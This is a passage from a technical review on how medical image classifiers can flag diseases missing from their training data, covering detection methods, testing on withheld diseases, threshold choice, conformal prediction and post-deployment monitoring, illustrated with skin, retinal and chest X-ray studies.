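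Rai et al. (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, had much less success on the tumour-cell images from OpenMIBOOD. With the two medical vision-language models they tested, their new method had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.36 on the harder images, compared with 0.97 and more than 0.99 on the easy ones. The same method reached 1.00 and 0.97 on brain scans, but differences between the image collections may have affected those results too.

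Detection results depended heavily on the pretrained model. One older method had an AUROC of 1.00 on the harder brain scans with the first model and 0.50 with the second. A hospital therefore can't rely on a detector's published result unless it uses the same pretrained model, and even then it should repeat the test on its own images.

*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025), focuses on unseen diseases that look like listed ones. Their method combines visual information at several levels of detail and generates artificial examples that are hard to tell from listed diseases. They report better detection than existing methods on three public medical datasets. Artificial examples can help when a hospital has no rare cases, though they may not resemble the next unseen disease.

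*Diagnosis by Composition* (2026) presents a different method for radiology. Its model learns visible findings that recur across diseases and recognises a new disease as a combination of them. When the researchers left one disease at a time out of training, the model detected all six left-out diseases better than the comparison models did, and the gains were statistically significant for four. The method works only if someone can name or describe the disease in advance, so it could help with a known disease for which a hospital has no images. The researchers did not test whether the model could notice a disease that nobody had described.

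Larger pretrained models are better at flagging some unseen tumours on microscope slides, but they have not solved the problem for similar-looking diseases in general. Their AUROCs on the harder tests range from below 0.5 to 1.00, and the tests differ too much to attribute the higher scores to model size alone.

### Matching the method to the situation

The best starting point depends on the data and on how much of the classifier the team can access.

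| Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|
| The product shows only its confidence | Softmax confidence, mainly to catch doubt between listed diseases; ask the manufacturer for access to raw scores or features |
| The team can read the features, and every listed disease has many cases | Mahalanobis distance or ViM |
| The team can read the features, but some listed diseases have few cases | Nearest-neighbour distance with a small k, checked separately for each disease |
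| The team can train several networks | An ensemble with varied pretraining, added to one of the other methods |
| The hospital has cases of dozens of rare diseases | A separate class for each rare disease, with the hierarchical penalty |
| The hospital has only a few rare diseases | Keep them for testing, where they are probably worth more than in training |
| Nearly all the images are normal | Anomaly detection, as a check on cases that the classifier calls normal |
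| The images are pathology slides, with few cases per disease | A pretrained vision-language model with text and example slides, as in ZIO |

No flagging score in these studies is reliable enough to protect patients from a dangerous disease that closely resembles a listed one. If the estimated harm from confusing the two is high, a direct safeguard is better than a general detector. For example, a skin service whose classifier doesn't list pyoderma gangrenosum could require a dermatologist's opinion before a surgeon operates on any ulcer the classifier labels an infected wound. This rule would apply whatever the flagging score, as long as the patient is stable enough to wait.

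Most services will also want a separate detector for damaged or irrelevant images, which are much easier to detect than unseen diseases, so a simple method may be enough. With separate detectors, staff can retake a blurred photograph without sending the patient to a specialist. However, using both increases false alarms. If each detector flags 5% of patients with listed diseases, together they could flag up to 10%.

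## Testing on withheld diseases and setting the flagging threshold

A hospital can withhold a known disease from the classifier's training data and then count how many cases of it the detector flags. This estimates the detection rate for diseases that nobody has seen yet, but the estimate depends heavily on which diseases the hospital withholds.

### Withholding whole diseases

The team first removes every case of a disease from the training data, including any in an "other" class or filed under an older name, then trains the classifier and the detector on the rest. If some cases stayed in, the test would measure how well the classifier recognises new patients with a disease it was trained on. In their experiment on the 2019 contest's skin images, Anudeep and Sundaresan list melanoma as both a training disease and a withheld one, and don't list squamous cell carcinoma as either. This is probably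 a misprint. If it isn't, some of the "unseen" images showed a disease the network had been trained on, and a detector would have been right not to flag them.

Next, the team splits the data by patient, so that nobody has images in both the training and test groups. One patient may have several photographs of the same rash, and a network can learn to recognise that person's skin or the background. A patient who has both a listed and a withheld disease should stay out of training. Anudeep and Sundaresan discarded every retinal image with more than one diagnosis, but a clinic can't discard patients who have more than one disease.

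Public collections can overlap without the team knowing. *How Low Can You Go?* (2023) notes that the RSNA pneumonia dataset of 30,000 chest X-rays is a subset of a larger collection from the US National Institutes of Health. A team that took listed findings from the small set and unseen ones from the large set could put the same X-ray in both groups. The benchmark used in *CLASP* (2026) combines the two sets and removes the duplicates. The shared origin then helps, because a classifier can't use differences between hospitals to pick out the unseen findings.

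The withheld diseases also need to be divided between validation and testing. If the team uses tinea to choose a detector or set its threshold, it can no longer use tinea to test that detector. Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by using different rare conditions for training, validation and testing.

### Which diseases to withhold and what to report

The most useful diseases to withhold look like a listed disease but need different treatment. For each entry on the classifier's list, a dermatologist can name the unlisted disease that would be most dangerous to confuse with it. In the imaginary skin service, the dermatologist would name tinea for eczema and pyoderma gangrenosum for infected wounds. The harm estimate then helps rank the pairs.

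Withholding whatever classes a dataset contains can produce a test with little clinical meaning. In a test on bowel tissue, Anudeep and Sundaresan withheld blank background, debris and normal bowel lining, and their detector had an AUROC of 0.69. A hospital can't tell from this result whether the detector would flag an unfamiliar cancer.

A single withheld disease may be unusually easy or hard to detect, so the team should rotate which diseases it withholds. With 25 listed diseases, it might withhold five, train a network on the other 20, test it, and repeat with the next five until it has withheld each disease once. This produces five networks, but the hospital will use a sixth, trained on all 25 diseases, so rotation tests the method more than it tests that network. To test the sixth network, the team needs cases of diseases that were never on the list, such as those too rare to train on.

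The results should include a detection rate for each withheld disease. An overall rate of 80% could combine 95% for a harmless condition with 300 test cases and 20% for a dangerous one with 75. Rates based on few cases also need a confidence interval. The 95% interval runs from 44% to 97% if a detector flags 8 of 10 cases, and from 71% to 87% if it flags 80 of 100.

Testers should break down false alarms in a similar way, by listed disease and by patient group. If 5% of a clinic's patients have dark skin, an overall false-alarm rate of 20% could be the average of 58% for those patients and 18% for everyone else. Patients with dark skin would then wait for a specialist far more often.

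A combined score can hide a classifier's failure to recognise unlisted diseases. ISIC (2019) ranked the teams in its skin diagnosis contest by their average accuracy over nine categories, one of which was "none of the others". Unlisted diseases made up a quarter of the test images but only a ninth of the score, so a team that never recognised one lost at most 11 percentage points. The winning algorithm lost nearly all of those points.

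### When the test images differ in more than the disease

Many published tests use images from another scanner or everyday photographs as their "unknowns", partly because they are easy to get. Anudeep and Sundaresan's results on skin show how much the choice of unknowns matters. The table gives the figures for their own method, with the threshold set so that 5% of images of listed diseases would cause a false alarm.

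| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Share that the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases kept out of training | 0.54 | 95% |
| Diabetic foot ulcers | 0.87 | 50% |
| Listed diseases, with the image damaged | 0.96 | 16% |
| Smartphone photographs of similar skin cancers | 0.99 | 3% |
| Everyday photographs | 1.00 | 0% |
| Average | 0.87 | 33% |

The smartphone photographs mostly show the kinds of disease the network had trained on, but the training images were taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument. The detector flagged 97% of the smartphone photographs and only 5% of the images of unseen diseases. Someone who read only the average of 0.87 would think it detected unfamiliar cases fairly well.

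Images from a new camera can also be harder to flag than images of a new disease. In *PROTON*, Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026) tested a standard flagging score for vision-language models on retinal photographs, with normal eyes and diabetic retinopathy as the listed classes. The AUROC was 0.54 for two unseen diseases, glaucoma and macular degeneration, and 0.76 for everyday photographs. It was 0.42, worse than guessing, for ultra-wide-field photographs of the retina, although Anudeep and Sundaresan's detector had flagged nearly all images of that type. Good or bad results on a new camera therefore don't predict results on a new disease.

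In some benchmarks, including much of OpenMIBOOD, the disease and the source of the images change together. The brain-scan test in *CLASP* compares healthy brains from one collection with brain tumours from another, so a high AUROC could reflect the tumours or the change of collection.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that detectors meant to find new classes had mostly relied on changes in image conditions. This went unnoticed because benchmarks either left out familiar classes photographed under new conditions or counted them as unknown. The paper proposes including such images in the test and requiring the detector to accept them as known.

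Researchers disagree about that requirement. Some argue that a classifier should cope with any change in image conditions, and that a detector should flag only new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) counters that some changes are harmless while others make a diagnosis impossible, and that medical training data can rarely cover them all. A hospital can check how a new scanner affects its classifier by running the classifier on images of listed diseases from that scanner. If accuracy holds up, flags on those images are false alarms. If accuracy collapses, the flags are useful, but they aren't evidence that the detector finds new diseases. To test whether it does, the team has to compare listed and withheld diseases from the same clinics and cameras, and report results for the other images separately.

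### What a threshold means for 10,000 patients

Suppose a detector flags 80% of patients with unseen diseases and 20% of patients with listed ones. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.88, somewhat better than the best combination in Google's study. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients in two clinics.

| | 2% have unseen diseases | 20% have unseen diseases |
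|---|---|---|
| Patients with unseen diseases | 200 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 160 | 1,600 |
| Missed | 40 | 400 |
| Patients with listed diseases | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Flagged falsely | 1,960 | 1,600 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7.5% | 50% |

In general, if p is the share of patients with unseen diseases, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

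The detector is the same in both clinics, but in the first one about 12 of every 13 flags are false, so clinicians there may learn to ignore them. Patients without a flag are fairly safe in that clinic, though. Only 1 in 197 of them has an unseen disease, compared with 1 in 17 in the second clinic.

A published AUROC doesn't depend on p, so a hospital can't use it to tell which of these situations to expect. The share of flags that are correct does depend on p, so a figure from a test set with many unseen cases is misleading. In Google's test set, where 44% of cases had unseen conditions, 76% of this detector's flags would be correct. To estimate its own p, a hospital can ask specialists to diagnose about a thousand consecutive patients and count those whose disease is not on the list.

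The hospital can usually get a good estimate of the false-alarm rate from its own patients with listed diseases. Its estimate of the detection rate is much less certain, because it comes from the withheld diseases, and the next unseen disease may be harder to flag.

### How the harm estimate moves the threshold

The team can use the harm estimate to decide how sensitive to make the threshold. The next table shows the same detector at four settings in the clinic where 2% of the 10,000 patients have unseen diseases. We assume that each false alarm takes away 0.02 days of full health, or about half an hour, through delay and extra tests. The last two columns show the days saved minus the days lost to false alarms, if each catch saves 0.4 days or 4 days on average. In the imaginary skin service, the 2,050 patients with unseen diseases lost 876 days, or 0.43 days each, which is close to the lower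 figure.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Caught | False alarms | Days saved at 0.4 per catch | Days saved at 4 per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 52 | 98 | 19 | 206 |
| 5% | 52% | 104 | 490 | 32 | 406 |
| 20% | 80% | 160 | 1,960 | 25 | 601 |
| 40% | 92% | 184 | 3,920 | −5 | 658 |

If each catch saves 0.4 days, the best of the four settings is the one with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the most sensitive one does more harm than good. If each catch saves 4 days, the most sensitive setting is best. Moving from a 20% to a 40% false-alarm rate catches 24 more patients but adds 1,960 false alarms, about 82 per extra catch. Since each false alarm loses 0.02 days, the move is worthwhile only if a catch saves more than about 1.6 days (82 × 0.02).

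Staffing may set a stricter limit. If specialists have time for 600 flagged patients out of 10,000, the clinic can't go beyond the 5% setting, which produces 594 flags. A more sensitive threshold would create a queue, and each false alarm would do more harm as the wait grew longer.

The average also combines diseases with very different losses. In the skin service, a patient with pyoderma gangrenosum lost 10.8 days on average and a patient with tinea lost 0.17. The team can therefore set a separate threshold for each of the classifier's labels. It would flag cases labelled "infected wound" more readily than cases labelled "eczema", because they are more likely to include a dangerous mistake.

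### A confidence threshold in the emergency department

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, tested a threshold on a classifier with only three labels: urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) and cellulitis. They developed it on 6,000 photographs of 4,815 patients from two South Korean emergency departments, and kept each patient's images in one group. The classifier correctly labelled 96 of 100 photographs from a third hospital.

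They then checked what would happen if the classifier gave no diagnosis when its confidence was below a threshold. At 0.80, it diagnosed 94 of the 100 images and deferred six, including two of its four errors. At 0.99, it deferred 12 images, including three of the errors. The remaining error was a case of shingles labelled as urticaria with a recorded confidence of 1.00, and none of the thresholds deferred it. After rounding to the nearest percent, 84 of the 100 images had a confidence of 1.00, and 83 of those were labelled correctly, so no threshold on the recorded values could have separated the error from the correct labels.

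All four errors involved listed diseases. Lee and colleagues had collected images by searching for patients with a confirmed diagnosis of one of the three diseases, so the test included no look-alikes. They also had no record of how many patients had come in with other skin conditions. The study therefore can't provide a detection rate for unseen diseases or the share of patients who have one.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that contact dermatitis, a drug rash or a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) would still get one of the three labels, and they conclude that hospitals should not rely on the algorithm alone for triage. Labeling a clot as cellulitis could be dangerous because the patient would get antibiotics instead of a blood thinner, the usual treatment.

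Nine staff members also classified the 100 images, first alone and later with the algorithm's label. They changed 93 answers, all from wrong to right, and 92 of the changes matched the label. But with one exception, they had already correctly classified the four images the algorithm got wrong, so the study provides little evidence of how they would respond to a convincing wrong label.

Lee and colleagues plan a larger study with deliberate errors and an "other" class that contains common look-alikes. To measure detection of unseen diseases, they would also have to keep some look-alikes out of training.

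### What happens to a flagged case

A flag protects a patient only if the clinic has decided how to respond to it. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that a clinic could use measures of uncertainty to choose between immediate action, further tests and monitoring, or to send cases to a human reviewer.

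Specialist review suits most flagged cases because a specialist can consider diseases that nobody anticipated, but it is also the most expensive choice. With a 20% false-alarm rate, more than a fifth of all patients would need it. Wrong labels can sway clinicians, so the software should hide the classifier's label until the specialist has recorded an opinion.

A further test is often quicker when the team knows which look-alike disease to check for. A clinic can check a skin scraping under a microscope for the fungus that causes tinea before prescribing a steroid cream. No such test can diagnose pyoderma gangrenosum, so a flagged ulcer should go to a dermatologist.

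Das and colleagues combined two flagging scores to sort unfamiliar images into those taken under changed conditions, those showing unseen diseases and irrelevant pictures, so that the clinic could retake the first group. The sorting reached an F1 score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. That is too low to let the software decide alone, because it might mistake an unseen disease for an image problem and the patient would only be sent for another photograph.

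The classifier can also give a broader diagnosis, such as "inflammatory rash" instead of "eczema". This helps if every disease in the group needs the same first treatment. But "red, scaly rash" covers both eczema and tinea, so a doctor given that label still can't safely prescribe a steroid. A broader label can also be wrong, as when the NIH classifier matched healthy infant brain tissue to a family of tumours, so the team should test the broader labels on withheld diseases too.

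Whichever route the clinic chooses, the message should state that the diagnosis is still open. Otherwise, clinicians might take the message as a sign that the disease is absent, as some may have done in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. The developer chooses a target such as 90%, and the method builds the sets so that they contain the true disease for at least that share of patients on average. This share is called *coverage*.

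The usual version needs calibration patients with confirmed diagnoses who were not in the training data. For each of them, the method computes a score for how badly the classifier did on the true disease, for example 1 minus the softmax output for that disease. It then sorts these scores from lowest to highest. With n calibration patients and an allowed error rate α, the cutoff is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For a new patient, the set includes every listed disease whose score is at or below the cutoff.

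With 99 calibration patients and an α of 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every disease with a share of at least 0.15. A patient with shares of 0.70 for eczema, 0.20 for psoriasis and 0.10 for acne gets the set "eczema or psoriasis".

The guarantee holds because the score of the new patient's true disease is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, provided the patient comes from the same population as the 99 others. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true for any classifier, although a bad one will produce large sets.

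The 90% is an average over all patients, and coverage for a particular disease can be much lower. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, applied the method to seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target only because the sets covered ordinary moles more often than required. Coverage for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma, was below the target. A clinic with more melanomas and fewer moles would therefore get lower overall coverage. Developers can calibrate each disease separately, but they need enough confirmed cases of each.

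The guarantee is also an average over possible groups of calibration patients, but a hospital usually calibrates once. Kladny and colleagues repeated the calibration many times on images of bowel tissue, aiming for 90% coverage. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, and with 200 images none did.

A change of hospital can reduce coverage far more. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 80% to 98% on patients from the original data source, but only 21% to 25% on patients from a different source.

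Even when coverage is good, the sets may not be useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with several experts' answers for each image. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. Mehrtens and colleagues note that the problem is worse with only two classes. If 90% of patients get the answer "benign or malignant" and the other 10% get a wrong single answer, the method meets its 90% coverage target, but no patient gets a useful answer.

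### Conformal prediction with unlisted diseases

The ordinary method can only put listed diseases in the set, so the set never includes the correct diagnosis for a patient whose disease is unlisted. If tinea is unlisted and a patient with tinea gets a share of 0.98 for eczema, the set contains only eczema and looks like a confident diagnosis.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this reduces coverage. If a share p of patients have a disease missing from the training data, the ordinary method covers at least 1 − α − p of all patients and at most 1 − p. With a 90% target, coverage is between 70% and 80% if 20% of patients have an unseen disease, and at least 88% if 2% do. A hospital could easily accept 88%, even though the prediction set is wrong for every patient with an unseen disease.

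One method can add a "joker" to its set of possible diagnoses, a symbol that stands for every disease missing from the data. It includes the joker unless there is enough evidence that the patient's disease has appeared before. That evidence comes partly from counting the diseases that appear only once in the data. If there are many, the next patient is fairly likely to have a new one. This idea goes back to the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists also use to estimate the chance of finding a new species.

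Suppose a hospital has 999 confirmed cases, and 29 of the diseases appear only once. The estimated chance that the next patient has a new disease is (29 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 3%. The method then compares the new patient with those 29 single cases, using a score for how closely each one resembles the more common diseases:

evidence value = (1 + number of single cases that look at least as familiar as the new patient) / 1,000

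A small value is evidence that the disease is not new. The hospital divides its 10% error allowance, for example into 9% for choosing among the known diseases and 1% for wrongly leaving out the joker. It then leaves the joker out if the value is 0.01 or less, which happens when at most nine of the 29 single cases look at least as familiar as the new patient. The method can also return the joker alone if there is strong evidence that the disease is new, but this uses another part of the allowance.

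With this addition, the sets meet the 90% target even when some diseases are unseen, provided that the joker counts as correct for every unseen disease. However, the answers become less informative. Reserving part of the error allowance makes the sets of known diseases larger, and some patients with known diseases get an unnecessary joker. A correct joker, like any other flag, does not identify the disease.

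The guarantee protects patients with new diseases less well than the overall target suggests. In the example, 3% of patients have a new disease, and the method may leave out the joker for a third of them, or 1% of all patients. If the hospital set that allowance at 3%, the joker would never appear, because the evidence value can't exceed 0.03, but the method would still meet its overall target. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, when new labels were rarest, the best-performing version always left out the joker and never covered them. The look-alike problem also remains, because a new disease that closely resembles a common one is the most likely to lose its joker.

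The counting also requires data that include rare diseases in their natural proportions. A curated dataset with at least 100 cases of every disease contains no disease that appears only once, so the estimated chance of a new disease would be close to zero. The method can't predict an epidemic either, because it assumes future patients resemble past ones.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on photographs of celebrities, where each person was a class, but not on patients. On the photographs, the method met its 80% target at every sample size, while the ordinary method fell short when the sample was small and many people were new. The strict guarantee applies when the hospital fixes the division of the error allowance in advance. The best-performing version chooses the division from the data, so its support comes instead from experiments and from theory about very large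 samples. A hospital that tries the method should measure how often the joker appears for withheld diseases, since overall coverage can be good even when the detection rate is zero.

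## Monitoring in use and confirming a new disease class

Once a classifier is in use, patients with unseen diseases may arrive at any time, and the hospital usually doesn't know which patients have them. Many products have no plan for finding these patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after release. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often rely on informal feedback, retrospective audits and reports of harm. The Mayo Clinic in the United States has deployed 17 of its own radiology algorithms and recently began to monitor them more closely. However, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note in *State of the AI* that few hospitals have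 published their practical experience.

### Signals and how late they arrive

The table lists what a hospital can monitor. The times are typical and vary between diseases.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | The same day | Unseen diseases that look familiar, and rare ones hidden among false alarms |
| Shift in image features | After hundreds or thousands of images | Diseases too rare to change the overall pattern |
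| Shift in predicted diagnoses | After hundreds or thousands of cases | A new disease spread over several labels or absorbed by a common one |
| Clinicians' overrides | Minutes to days | Mistakes that the clinician also makes |
| Biopsy or laboratory test | Days to weeks | Patients whom nobody tests |
| Response to treatment, or a return visit | Weeks to months | Diseases that clear up anyway, and patients who go elsewhere |

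Flags and shifts appear early because they don't depend on confirmed diagnoses, but for the same reason they can't establish that a diagnosis was wrong. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated classifier that receives 300 cases a day. Its precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without confirmed outcomes gave a reliable warning. When confirmed outcomes were available immediately, a monitor that used them raised an alarm soon after the decline began. With the delays of months to years that are realistic in mental health care, it never raised one during the simulation. Because of such delays, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends using confirmed outcomes mainly for periodic audits.

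Hospitals can track any of these signals on a control chart, which plots a number over time and marks the range that chance would normally produce. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, combine such charts with out-of-distribution detection. A value outside the chart's range means something has probably changed. People then have to find the cause, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians investigate together.

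### When COVID-19 reached a chest X-ray classifier

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested monitoring on COVID-19 when it was a new disease. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario, and a classifier for 14 findings that did not include COVID-19. During the first wave, the classifier's average AUROC, a measure of how well it separated X-rays with a finding from those without, hardly changed. A statistical test that compared image features and classifier outputs between earlier and later months did detect the change in the data, though with a delay.

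The AUROC stayed stable partly because of how the classifier was scored. Software recorded which of the 14 findings each radiologist's report mentioned. COVID-19 was not one of the 14, so the classifier's failure to name it could not count as an error. Any hospital that scores its classifier only on listed diseases will miss such errors, however quickly the confirmed diagnoses arrive.

The test's success is weak evidence that it would detect other new diseases, because COVID-19 spread fast and produced a pattern in both lungs that had been uncommon before. Patients with other diseases also stayed away from hospital, which may have contributed to the alarm. In a separate experiment, Kore and colleagues replaced part of a random sample with male patients to see how large a change had to be for the test to detect it. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected the change once they had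 replaced 40% of the sample, but with 500 images it did not detect the change at any level they tried. A disease that affects one patient in 200 would change the data far less.

An alarm also doesn't prove that the classifier has become less accurate. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. A monitor of the classifier's features raised an alarm for 97% of these changes, and a monitor of its raw scores did so for 52%. They then changed the features only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The feature monitor raised an alarm every time, and the raw-score monitor never did.

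A monitor may raise an alarm because of a change in image features to which the classifier's final layer gives almost no weight. This is a false alarm if the only concern is accuracy on the diseases the classifier was trained to recognize. But it could be the only warning of an unseen disease, because the evidence against the familiar label may lie in those features. Someone should look at a sample of the images before dismissing the alarm.

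### When the mix of listed diseases changes

A classifier can also become less accurate when familiar diseases become more or less common. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google skin classifier on 2,500 cases from clinics around San Francisco. Infections such as tinea and shingles were more common there than in the training data. The classifier's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74% of cases when clinicians took the photographs and 71% when patients did. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the training data, these figures rose to 84% and 79%.

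Conditions that were uncommon in the training data also made up more of the low-confidence cases. If a hospital opens a clinic in a new area and its flag rate rises, the cause may therefore be listed diseases that were uncommon in the classifier's training data. Adjusting the confidence scores to the new mix recovered about 4 percentage points of accuracy on clinicians' photographs and 8 on patients' photographs, without retraining. The adjustment would not help with a disease that has no label, and Rikhye and colleagues had excluded conditions that the classifier didn't support.

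### Why the total flag rate misses rare diseases

Suppose the imaginary skin service uses the earlier detector that flags 80% of patients with unseen diseases and 20% of the others. A new disease then begins to affect 0.5% of its patients. If the flag rate was 20% before, it becomes

0.995 × 20% + 0.005 × 80% = 20.3%

The service sees about 400 patients per working day and normally flags 80 of them. Chance alone often moves that number up or down by eight, while the new disease adds about one flag a day.

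A standard formula gives the number of cases needed to detect the difference with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real change, at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed:

n = (1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.203 × 0.797))² / 0.003² ≈ 140,000

At 100,000 cases a year, that takes nearly 17 months, during which about 700 patients will have had the disease. The formula also assumes that the service knows its old flag rate exactly and that nothing else changes. If a new camera raised the false-alarm rate from 20% to 21%, it would change the total number of flagged cases more than three times as much as the disease does.

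Counting flags separately for each predicted diagnosis can make the change much easier to see. Suppose the classifier normally labels 2% of cases "infected wound" and gives every patient with the new disease that label. Flagged infected wounds rise from 0.4% of all cases to about 0.8%, and by the same formula, detecting this rise takes only 2,500 cases, or just over six working days. A service that watches 27 labels needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, but fewer than 5,000 cases are still enough. The gain is smaller if the classifier gives the new disease a common label, such as eczema. If eczema makes up 20% of cases, the service would need about 21,000 cases.

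For a disease that affects 1 patient in 5,000, the hospital needs about 15,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^15,000 ≈ 0.95

The number of cases a hospital needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one patient with the disease is roughly 3 divided by the disease's frequency. It needs more cases to flag such a patient, because the detector misses some. With an 80% detection rate, the hospital needs about 19,000 cases for a 95% chance of flagging at least one, and with the 9% rate from the retinal experiment it needs more than 160,000. The 19,000 cases would also produce about 3,800 false alarms, so a reviewer would still have to recognise that one of the flagged patients has something unusual.

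### Overrides and biopsies in skin cancer services

The most detailed data from routine use concern DERM, a program from the British company Skin Analytics that examines magnified photographs of suspicious skin lesions. It can label a lesion as one of three common skin cancers, an early or possible precursor of cancer, or benign. If several labels are plausible, it reports the most serious one, even if another is more likely. Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) use it to decide which patients can leave the urgent cancer pathway without seeing a specialist.

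*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), which has co-authors from Skin Analytics, analysed 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes from two NHS hospitals. Nineteen were rare skin cancers, such as sarcomas and a lymphoma, for which the classifier, DERM, has no label. DERM classified 16 of them as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, labels that still sent the patients to a specialist. It classified the other three as benign: two deposits of melanoma beneath normal-looking skin, which a review panel later judged unsuitable for the service, and a lymphoma.

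Labelling a rare cancer as a familiar one was usually safe here because both led to the same next step. The same mistake would be more dangerous in a system that chose the treatment. Nineteen cases are also too few to show how DERM would handle any particular rare cancer.

During the study, a dermatologist checked every patient whom DERM marked for discharge and overturned between 36% and 49% of those decisions, depending on the hospital and software version. Of the 1,317 patients whose discharge was overturned, 12 turned out to have skin cancer. Most overrides therefore reflected a reviewer's caution, and a rise in the override rate could mean only that a more cautious dermatologist has joined the rota. The reasons for individual overrides are more informative than the rate. For prostate biopsies, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends recording the software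 version, the scanner and staining conditions, the AI's answer, why the pathologist accepted or rejected it, and the final diagnosis.

Counting the biopsies that contradict a classifier's label is a poor way to detect a new disease class, because mismatches can be common anyway. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at another NHS hospital. Among 318 biopsied lesions that no dermatologist had reviewed remotely, DERM's label matched the exact biopsy diagnosis in 28.6%, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists who saw the patients in person. Part of the gap arises because DERM reports the most serious plausible label. The hospital would learn more by listing the final diagnoses of the mismatched lesions and looking for one that keeps recurring.

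Earnshaw and colleagues also found four cancers among lesions that DERM had called benign and that would have led to discharge without human review. All four were common types that DERM has labels for. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature, whereas Thomas and colleagues considered their own results good enough to remove it for low-risk lesions. The newer version of DERM in the earlier study had missed no cancers among the cases that dermatologists overturned, so the two groups disagree partly about how much weight to give four further cases from one hospital.

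Many patients never get a confirmed diagnosis. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, reviewed company data on 85,955 lesions in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Only 27,747 (32%) had been assessed in hospital with a recent version of the classifier DERM and had a final outcome that could count towards its sensitivity. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so confirmation is most likely to be missing when the classifier and the doctor have both wrongly judged a lesion harmless.

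Thomas and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for patients who came back with the same lesion. No lesion discharged during the study had returned as a confirmed cancer, though a slow-growing cancer could take longer to reappear and some patients may have gone elsewhere. Thomas and colleagues advise manufacturers and hospitals to agree before launch on who will supply pathology reports and how often.

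### Audits of unflagged cases

If a disease missing from the training data gets a confident label and the clinician agrees with it, no flag or override draws attention to the case, but a random audit can still find it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software has called normal, because staff report too few adverse events for a hospital to rely on those reports.

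Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, describe an audit of Google's software, which had screened about 600,000 patients in southern India for diabetic eye disease. Roughly once a quarter, the team drew about 400 images at random from all uses of the software, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. The published analysis covers 4,537 patients. The software detected 97.0% of severe cases. It graded the other four as moderate disease but still referred them.

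The audit was well suited to checking listed conditions but could easily have missed an unseen one. The graders recorded only the severity of diabetic retinopathy and whether the patient had diabetic macular edema, a related swelling. The analysis also left out images the three graders could not agree on, and an unfamiliar disease is a likely cause of disagreement. An audit for unseen diseases should ask what the patient has, with "something else" as a possible answer, and keep the disputed cases for further review. The auditors should also answer before they see the classifier's label.

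Suppose the skin service audits 400 unflagged patients a quarter and the new disease affects 0.5% of all its patients. With the detector that catches 80% of cases, about 1 in 800 unflagged patients has the disease, and the audit has a 39% chance of including at least one. With a detector as weak as the one in the retinal experiment, about 1 in 210 has it, and the chance rises to 85%. If the audit finds no unseen disease, up to about 0.75% of unflagged patients (3 divided by 400) could still have one.

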